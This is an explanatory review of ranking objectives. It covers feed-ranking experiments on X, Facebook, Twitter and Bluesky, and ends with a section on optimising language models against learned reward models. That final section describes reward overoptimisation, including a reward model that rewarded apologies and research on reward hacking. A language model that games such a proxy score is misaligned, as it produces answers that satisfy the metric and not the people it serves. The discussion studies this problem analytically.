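| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic to chronological |
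|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved the three political attitudes in the table about 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not significantly change any of these attitudes. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, party identification or well-being.

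The estimated effects of turning engagement ranking on are not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in views of Zelensky, for example, runs from 1.8 to 13 percentage points. Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing, but the sample was too small to be sure.

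A small sample cannot explain the lack of effect from switching off, because three times as many people took part in that half of the trial as in the other. Switching off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, and the published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal anywhere near 0.12 would have been easy to detect. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates should add up to about zero, but they add up to 0.14, which is nearly three standard errors from zero.

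The trial changed more than the ranking, however, because the algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow. The trial's results therefore show the effect of X's whole recommendation system in 2023, and they can't separate the effect of the weights on likes and replies from the effect of the wider choice of posts.

### Why the effect may last

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see on each feed. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those on the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts on the chronological feed and 11% on the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32% to 33%.

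Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed. The chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, so it keeps showing people posts from accounts they found through the algorithm.

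The researchers tested this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed with those of people who had stayed on chronological order throughout. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group's feeds, a difference that had not existed before the trial. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and Gauthier and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

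The table fits the same explanation. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people who had started on the chronological feed gave answers close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. However, these groups had chosen different feeds before the trial, so the comparison between them is not randomised.

Differences between those groups are also the main alternative explanation for the asymmetry. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Reweighting can't remove personality differences that the survey did not measure, such as a wish for control. A more direct test, which the trial did not include, would switch the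 algorithm on for some people, switch it off again and survey them months later.

### What a null result from switching off can show

Participants in the 2020 trial were already fairly heavy users of Facebook and Instagram, and many had spent years choosing friends, pages and groups while the platforms ranked their feeds. The trial measured how three months without the ranking affected them, but not how the ranking had affected them before the trial.

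Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this with testing a language app by asking long-time users to give it up for a week. Their fluency would hardly fall, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. This kind of lasting effect is called *hysteresis*.

So the null result doesn't show whether Facebook's ranking never had much effect on political attitudes or had an effect that lasted after the ranking was turned off. To conclude from it that the choice of ranking is irrelevant, you would have to assume that attitudes would return to their earlier state within three months. On X, they did not shift back within seven weeks.

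Facebook's algorithm may not have had the same hidden effect as X's. Political posts made up about 14% of participants' Facebook feeds and nearly half of the posts recorded on X, although the two studies classified posts differently. The effects on X also depended on what its algorithm promoted in the summer of 2023. Persistence is a poor explanation for the most prominent null result of 2020, on affective polarisation, because switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation on X either. Seven weeks may be too short to change such a stable attitude, though a browser-based trial did change it by moving hostile political posts up or down within X's feed.

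Other evidence suggests that changing exposure has little short-term effect on attitudes. In July 2026, researchers published a three-month trial that cut content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users. According to AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), the reduction had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. This makes it less likely that the 2020 result was a fluke. But this trial also removed something people had already been exposed to, so the same objection about lasting effects applies.

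The lasting effects on X also complicate the claim that users and surroundings, rather than the objective, decide what a feed does, because those surroundings may partly result from the objective's earlier use. The ranking had helped determine which accounts users followed, but someone who only tested switching the algorithm off would conclude that the followed accounts mattered and the ranking did not.

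### What trials of individual users miss

Even a trial that switches ranking on changes the feed for only a few people, while nearly everyone else in the network keeps the old one. On Facebook, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the default ranking and reshared. Each group therefore received some of the other group's treatment, which tends to make the measured difference smaller than the effect of changing everyone's feed.

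Effects can also spread from participants to their friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a trial in which Facebook showed American users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their contacts. Comparing individuals would have revealed less than a fifth of the total. Eckles suspects that the 2020 trial created a feedback loop in which people who logged in less would post less, receive fewer likes and comments, and then log in even less. When everyone's feed changes, that loop also runs between friends.

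User-level trials also miss the effect of ranking on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that authors learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Suppose engagement ranking would show an angry version of a post to 10,000 people and a calm version to 6,000. If a trial gives one user in every 10,000 a chronological feed, the author loses about one reader of the angry version and has the same reason as before to write it. The chronological group then sees the newest posts that authors wrote for an engagement-ranked audience.

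Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...*, thought that some commentators went too far in treating the 2020 studies as clearing the platforms of rewarding divisive content, because the studies hardly changed those rewards. It is uncertain how much turning off engagement ranking for everyone would change the supply of such content, and the direction of the change is not obvious. A chronological feed would remove the advantage of posts that provoke a reaction, but it would also reward authors for posting more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most trials to understate the effects of social media because of what the trials omit. That is a good reason to give a null result less weight, but it isn't evidence of a large effect.

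A simulation can change the feed for everyone at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built one from retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. Their model separates which posts users see from which of those they retweet. In every month they simulated, giving all users a chronological feed modestly reduced retweeting, spread each user's retweets over more accounts, and left fewer separate groups of accounts with little shared audience.

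Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users, by contrast, clustered with their own party as much under newest-first order as before. The two simulations measured different kinds of separation, so they don't directly contradict each other. Pisani and colleagues checked their model against real behaviour, and it followed month-to-month changes in engagement well and in segregation moderately well. But the model takes the posts that politicians and news outlets published as given, so it captures how a change of ranking might reorganise audiences and leaves out how authors would respond.

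The best practical remedy is to randomise whole communities instead of individuals, so that most of a person's friends have the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies already use such designs to test product features. The trial would also have to run long enough for users to notice which of their posts no longer reach people.

### Instagram's case for ranking

Platforms argue that engagement ranking gives people a better feed. In September 2026 the Australian government was consulting on a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that would require platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that users' satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, and people miss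 more of what they want to see.

The fall in engagement is weak evidence for his case, since the ranking maximises engagement. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, adds that the bill's supporters regard time on the platform as part of the harm, so they hope use will fall. Satisfaction is better evidence, since it is closer to what users want from the feed. The 2020 trial also gives the platforms some support, as the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content.

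People's stated preferences are mixed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users lean towards algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. On X in 2023, people who had chosen the chronological feed used the platform slightly more often than other users.

Mosseri's comparison also has the weakness of every trial that only switches ranking off. Someone who has used Instagram for years may follow hundreds of brands because the ranking rarely showed their posts. Switching ranking off brings all those brands back into the feed at once, and, as Constantin points out, they still post as often as they learned to under ranking. A fall in satisfaction may therefore reflect a list of accounts that people built for a different kind of feed. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly giving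 new users one feed or the other from their first day and asking both groups some months later how satisfied they were.

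## Replacing engagement with other ranking objectives

A platform can keep ranking posts but change what the ranking measures, as Facebook did in January 2018. Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations. Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) internally.

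### From likes to comments

According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook put the measure together in little more than a month, after likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017. Its staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They then gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5 points, and a comment, message or reshare of some length 30 points. Interactions between strangers counted for 0.3 of the full value.

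These weights strongly favoured discussion over approval. A post with 30 likes and 10 long comments scored 330 points, about twice as many as one with 100 likes and 2 long comments.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. The decline in comments slowed and more people used Facebook each day. But in the summer of 2018, many users told the company's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had dropped, and researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". A Polish party's social media team estimated that it had increased the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80% because of the change.

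Facebook adjusted the formula several times. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts about health and civic matters based on how far it expected them to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Later that year it planned to cut the "angry" emoji from 1.5 points to zero. Staff also proposed extending the change on reshares to other topics. Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to serve users better, but according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch the extension "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

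Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, and added in a memo that polarisation had fallen in several countries where social media use is high. These are good reasons to doubt that one ranking change divided a country, but they don't address the narrower complaint that the new weights rewarded worse posts. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

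None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Parties and publishers were describing their own conduct, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. The accounts also conflict. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook declined, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note as evidence that time in the News Feed rose. Experiments that change only the ranking provide stronger evidence.

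### What people say they want

Designers who rank by engagement treat clicks, replies and viewing time as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. The two can differ, since a person may reply angrily to a post but wish never to see another like it.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 Twitter users' engagement-ranked timelines, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

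| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

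Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but liked the political ones less than those they would have seen in newest-first order. Milli's team had expected the engagement timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Instead, it left them feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, all four emotions the survey asked about. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, later research on X found a similar mismatch, with the ranking more likely to amplify posts at odds with the values users said they held.

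The obvious remedy is to rank by stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked ones, and readers felt happier after reading them.

But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those after the engagement timeline. Earlier work on Facebook had found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with ranking by stated preference showing people less from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side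 may be partly a deliberate choice, while other kinds of favouritism are more automatic.

A small change to the tie-breaking rule removed much of the problem. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and the first simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply and users saw no more tweets from their own side than in the other timelines.

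Nobody used the simulated timelines. The pool held only twenty tweets, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Readers gave the preference and emotion ratings in the same survey. Some of the gain in happiness would appear in any set of a reader's favourite tweets.

### Bridging-based ranking and accurate beliefs

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X uses a version of it in Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts. Bridging avoids the one-sidedness of stated preferences because a post needs approval from more than one side.

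Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested it in a miniature social network. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people, half of them liberals and half conservatives, then gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and gave their views again. The researchers chose the posts in five ways:

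- **Random order.**
- **Total engagement:** the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- **Personalised engagement:** the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based ranking:** the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side. The aim is to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks.

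To compare two rankings, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each and counted how often one group did better than the other. On the matters of opinion, bridging moved people closer together than personalised engagement did in 65% of comparisons, but it beat random order in only 35%. On the predictions, intelligence-based ranking led to more accurate group averages than random order in 67% of comparisons and than personalised engagement in 60%, but less accurate averages than total engagement in 83%.

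Personalised engagement, the ranking most like a commercial feed, did worse than every other ranking on both consensus and accuracy, yet readers rated its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes. Total engagement seems to have informed readers better, but they found its posts the least civil and the most emotional. Both rankings maximise engagement, but total engagement counts every vote, while personalised engagement counts only approval from the reader's own side. Changing which votes counted affected how much people liked the feed and, it seems, how well it informed them.

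The ratings are stronger evidence than the changes in belief. Each ranking had only about 200 readers, so different groups of 100 drawn from them share many readers, and a tiny difference between two rankings can decide most of the comparisons. If two rankings had identical effects, the average result would still be at least as lopsided as 65 to 35 more than one time in three, and at least as lopsided as 83 to 17 about one time in twenty. These are rough estimates that treat the three topics as independent. Accuracy also depended on the outcomes of only three predictions.

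Burton's team published a fuller account in 2026. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), the effects varied greatly by topic, and neither alternative was better in every case. The weak result for bridging may be partly due to its formula, which can favour posts that hardly anyone likes. For example, a post with ten upvotes from each side has a more even ratio than one with ninety from liberals and eighty from conservatives.

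### Less from extreme accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues used this to test three rankings for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, and *Nature* published the results in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, to a feed ranked by engagement, a newest-first feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

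Compared with newest-first order, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the nearly 80% figure probably refers to outrage.

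People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also saw more toxic posts but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it really was. Brady suspects that toxic posts attract arguments, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

Engagement ranking did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. But hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or outraged posts on any of the feeds, so there was little such behaviour to change. A small minority of users write and spread most of the extreme content on a network, and a sample of 2,000 may contain too few of them to show how they respond.

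The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The university's two descriptions of the feed differ. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, whereas Kellogg Insight says it only gave certain accounts less prominence and did not judge content. If the ranking penalised toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity was to be expected, and the gain in enjoyment is more informative. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on other platforms may respond differently.

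### Moving hostile posts on X

A designer can also keep an engagement-ranked feed but change how it treats one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the trial mentioned earlier that changed affective polarisation. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

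The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension altered feeds only in the last seven days. In one experiment, it moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

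Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 points and 0.17 to 4.79 points), but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

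Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when hostile posts were rarer, and more when such posts were more common. The day after the trial, the groups no longer differed significantly in the emotions they reported. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in feelings about the other party lasted longer than that.

The trial found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. However, people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and people shown more reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Differences of this size would matter to a company if they were real, but the trial was too small to tell whether they were.

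### Five alternatives over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several objectives at once and for much longer. The researchers held a competition for new rankings, picked three of the entries and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 American users in the study included a control group that kept each platform's normal ranking.

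- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** showed people political posts that cut across party lines, for example a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
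- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 credible news organisations of varied politics, matched to the reader's interests.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Over the past four decades, that gap has widened by an average of about 0.6 points a year. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between the parties or support for political violence.

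All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but only those for Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) were statistically significant. The trial couldn't establish that any one ranking was better than another. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two rankings takes about 40,000 people in each group, and these groups had about 1,400. Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number needed, but probably not by enough.

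Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Most of this came from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), while the ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity had no significant effect. Add News was designed to increase people's knowledge of the news. It did not measurably do so, but it reduced polarisation as much as any of the other rankings.

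Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray says the team does not know why. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that use fell on two of the three platforms despite the headline. He speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief. Another possibility is that X's formula never maximised time, since the ranking with the highest weighted total of predicted actions is not necessarily the one that keeps people on the platform longest.

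Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms may be able to do more social good without hurting their business. The result for X supports this if the business depends on time spent on the platform, but their pooled figures can hide differences between rankings. For instance, Diverse Approval significantly reduced time spent on X.

The trial had two main weaknesses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants kept their usual feeds on their phones, which would make the measured effects smaller. Also, only 3,739 of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey answered the last one. Dropout was similar in every group, which reduces the risk of bias in comparing them, but people who keep a research extension for months may not be typical users.

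### Effects on exposure, attitudes and behaviour

Changing the objective had larger effects on what people saw than on what they thought or did.

| Study | What people saw | What they thought | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement ranking: more anger in tweets (0.47 SD) | Felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) | Not measured |
| Brady's trial, from Northwestern University | Engagement ranking: outrage and political content up about 37%, later nearly 80% | Saw their network as more hostile to the other party | No significant change |
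| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts down 91% or up 23% | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | More bridging posts, or up to 15% news | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | Time changed by less than half a minute a day |

This contrast is partly unsurprising, because a ranking acts directly on what appears in a feed, while people's views of the other party also come from family, television and many years of politics. Exposure is also a less demanding test of a new objective. Piccardi's extension moved posts that a language model had flagged as hostile, so it was bound to change how many of those posts people saw. Survey answers about the other party were not part of any of the rankings, so they are the kind of outcome a swap experiment should measure.

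On that stricter test, the objective still made a difference. Piccardi's participants all used the same platform and had chosen which accounts to follow before the trial began. Random assignment decided which of them saw more or less hostility, and their feelings about the other party changed accordingly. This counts against the strong form of the claim that users and surroundings decide the outcome, but the effects were small enough that users and surroundings could still explain much of it.

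By contrast, the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram found that newest-first order did not change affective polarisation. Stray thinks the results differ because the 2020 studies did not specifically promote bridging content. That is plausible, because newest-first order improved Facebook's feed in some ways and worsened it in others, and these changes could have offset one another. But the results may not conflict, since the 2020 trial could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

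The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some support to the claim that most sensible proxies serve the goal about equally well. Five quite different objectives all seemed to reduce polarisation slightly, and nobody could say which was best. But this supports the claim only for polarisation, and the same rankings may have differed in how pleasant they made the platforms. In the Copenhagen experiment, the ranking that readers found most insightful did worst on accuracy, so choosing by users' ratings would have led to a different feed than choosing by accuracy.

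### The replacements are proxies too

Each of these alternatives measures something other than what its designers want. A person's "yes" to a tweet is a proxy for its value to them, and Milli's simulation shows how selecting tweets by that answer can favour views the person finds agreeable. Approval from both parties is a proxy for mutual understanding. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated network. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. A bridging ranking reduced those posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were. Neither ranking would suit a designer whose goal is to give people an accurate picture of what others think.

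The software that scores posts adds errors of its own. Stray's team had planned to promote "nuance" as one of the bridging qualities but dropped it after finding that the software mostly measured comment length. They also removed scores for profanity and flirtation, which too often flagged constructive comments. If a platform had used the nuance score, writers could have raised their ranking by writing longer comments.

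Only a few thousand readers had the new feeds in these experiments, so no one had a reason to tailor posts to them. Facebook's 2018 change applied to everyone, and some political parties and publishers soon learned what it rewarded. MSI had also begun as an attempt to measure something better than passive use, and it drew on a survey of 69,000 people.

Stray and colleagues expect politicians and journalists to adapt to their rankings by writing more constructively, because that would bring them more readers. Some probably would, but others might just imitate the qualities the software measures, for example by wrapping an attack in compassionate language. Which response is more common depends on how hard the score is to fake. A score based on approval votes from people on both sides is probably harder to fake than one based on wording alone.

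Several members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. If those feeds attract enough readers to matter to authors, researchers will be able to observe how people write for the feeds.

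## Optimising a language model against a learned score of human approval

Chatbot developers want answers people approve of, but they can't have a person judge every answer a model writes during training. So they train a reward model to predict these judgements and use its score as the objective function. The score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for a useful answer.

### From comparisons to a score

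A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of such choices, developers take another language model, change it to output a single number as a score, and train it to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. In the usual method, the gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer, which is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first answer scores 2 points higher.

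The simplest use of the score is *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer doesn't change which one is kept, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Best-of-*n* selection can also outperform reinforcement learning, as it did with WebGPT, an OpenAI research model that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 64 answers gave better results, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

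Researchers often compare optimisation pressure across methods using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n* selection, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, so choosing the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of 3.6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. In early work on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically train to about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

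### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring human approval at every level of optimisation pressure would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model defined what counted as good, they could measure how well the language model met the goal as often as they liked.

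The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and his co-authors call this *overoptimisation*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score *R* well:

- Best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how fast it erodes. The researchers chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. According to this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where it equals *α*²/4*β*, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Doubling *d* quadruples the KL divergence, so a score that peaked at the best of 32 would return to its starting level at about the best of 60,000. Halving *β* would double both the height of the peak and its distance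 from the start.

Larger proxies did better. In best-of-*n* selection, *α* rose and *β* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while in reinforcement learning only *β* changed. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial gain that repeating the same comparisons four times did not. The proxies all learned from the same gold model, so comparing them comes close to a swap experiment, and the choice of proxy clearly changed how much of the goal the optimisation achieved.

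The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall mainly to noise in the proxy, and the later fall to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Some methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that their results also deteriorate as the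 model moves further from its starting point.

### A better proxy or a larger search?

A simple model separates the effect of the proxy from the effect of the search. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the expected quality of an answer with a given score. The figures below are calculated from that formula and do not appear in their paper.

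| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation of proxy with quality | Expected quality, best of 100 | Expected quality, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect proxy) | 1 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.22 |

Choosing the best of 100 answers with the more accurate of the two imperfect proxies gives a better answer than choosing the best of 10,000 with the less accurate one. Matching that result with the less accurate proxy would take more than 50 million answers.

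In this model, expected quality is the correlation between proxy and quality multiplied by the expected quality under a perfect proxy, so it rises in proportion to the correlation. A larger search helps much less, because the expected maximum of *N* normal draws grows only like √(2 log *N*). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result in its analysis of best-of-*n* selection.

Recent experiments suggest that this model is more realistic than it looks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that each proxy reached in searches of up to 8,192 answers. This score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory of choosing among independent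 normal draws predicts. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxies, compared with 80.3% for a plain square root. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that returns to more data diminish quickly.

In their theory, the possible gain is limited by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore lets developers increase the KL divergence by only a fixed number of nats before they risk overoptimisation.

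The bell-curve model can't explain why the gold score rises and then falls, which requires a different kind of error. With independent normal errors, more search always improves quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this stays true when the error is correlated with the goal, provided that the two jointly follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error.

### Errors with heavy tails

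A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If the errors in the score follow a bell curve, an answer with a very high score is usually both fairly good and fairly overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it is more likely to be an ordinary answer whose score is far too high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the consequences for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then levels off as selection tightens, so further selection is useless. If the error follows a power law, whose tail is heavier, the expected goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. Under their rough safety rule for power-law errors, a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal means that selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely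 selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

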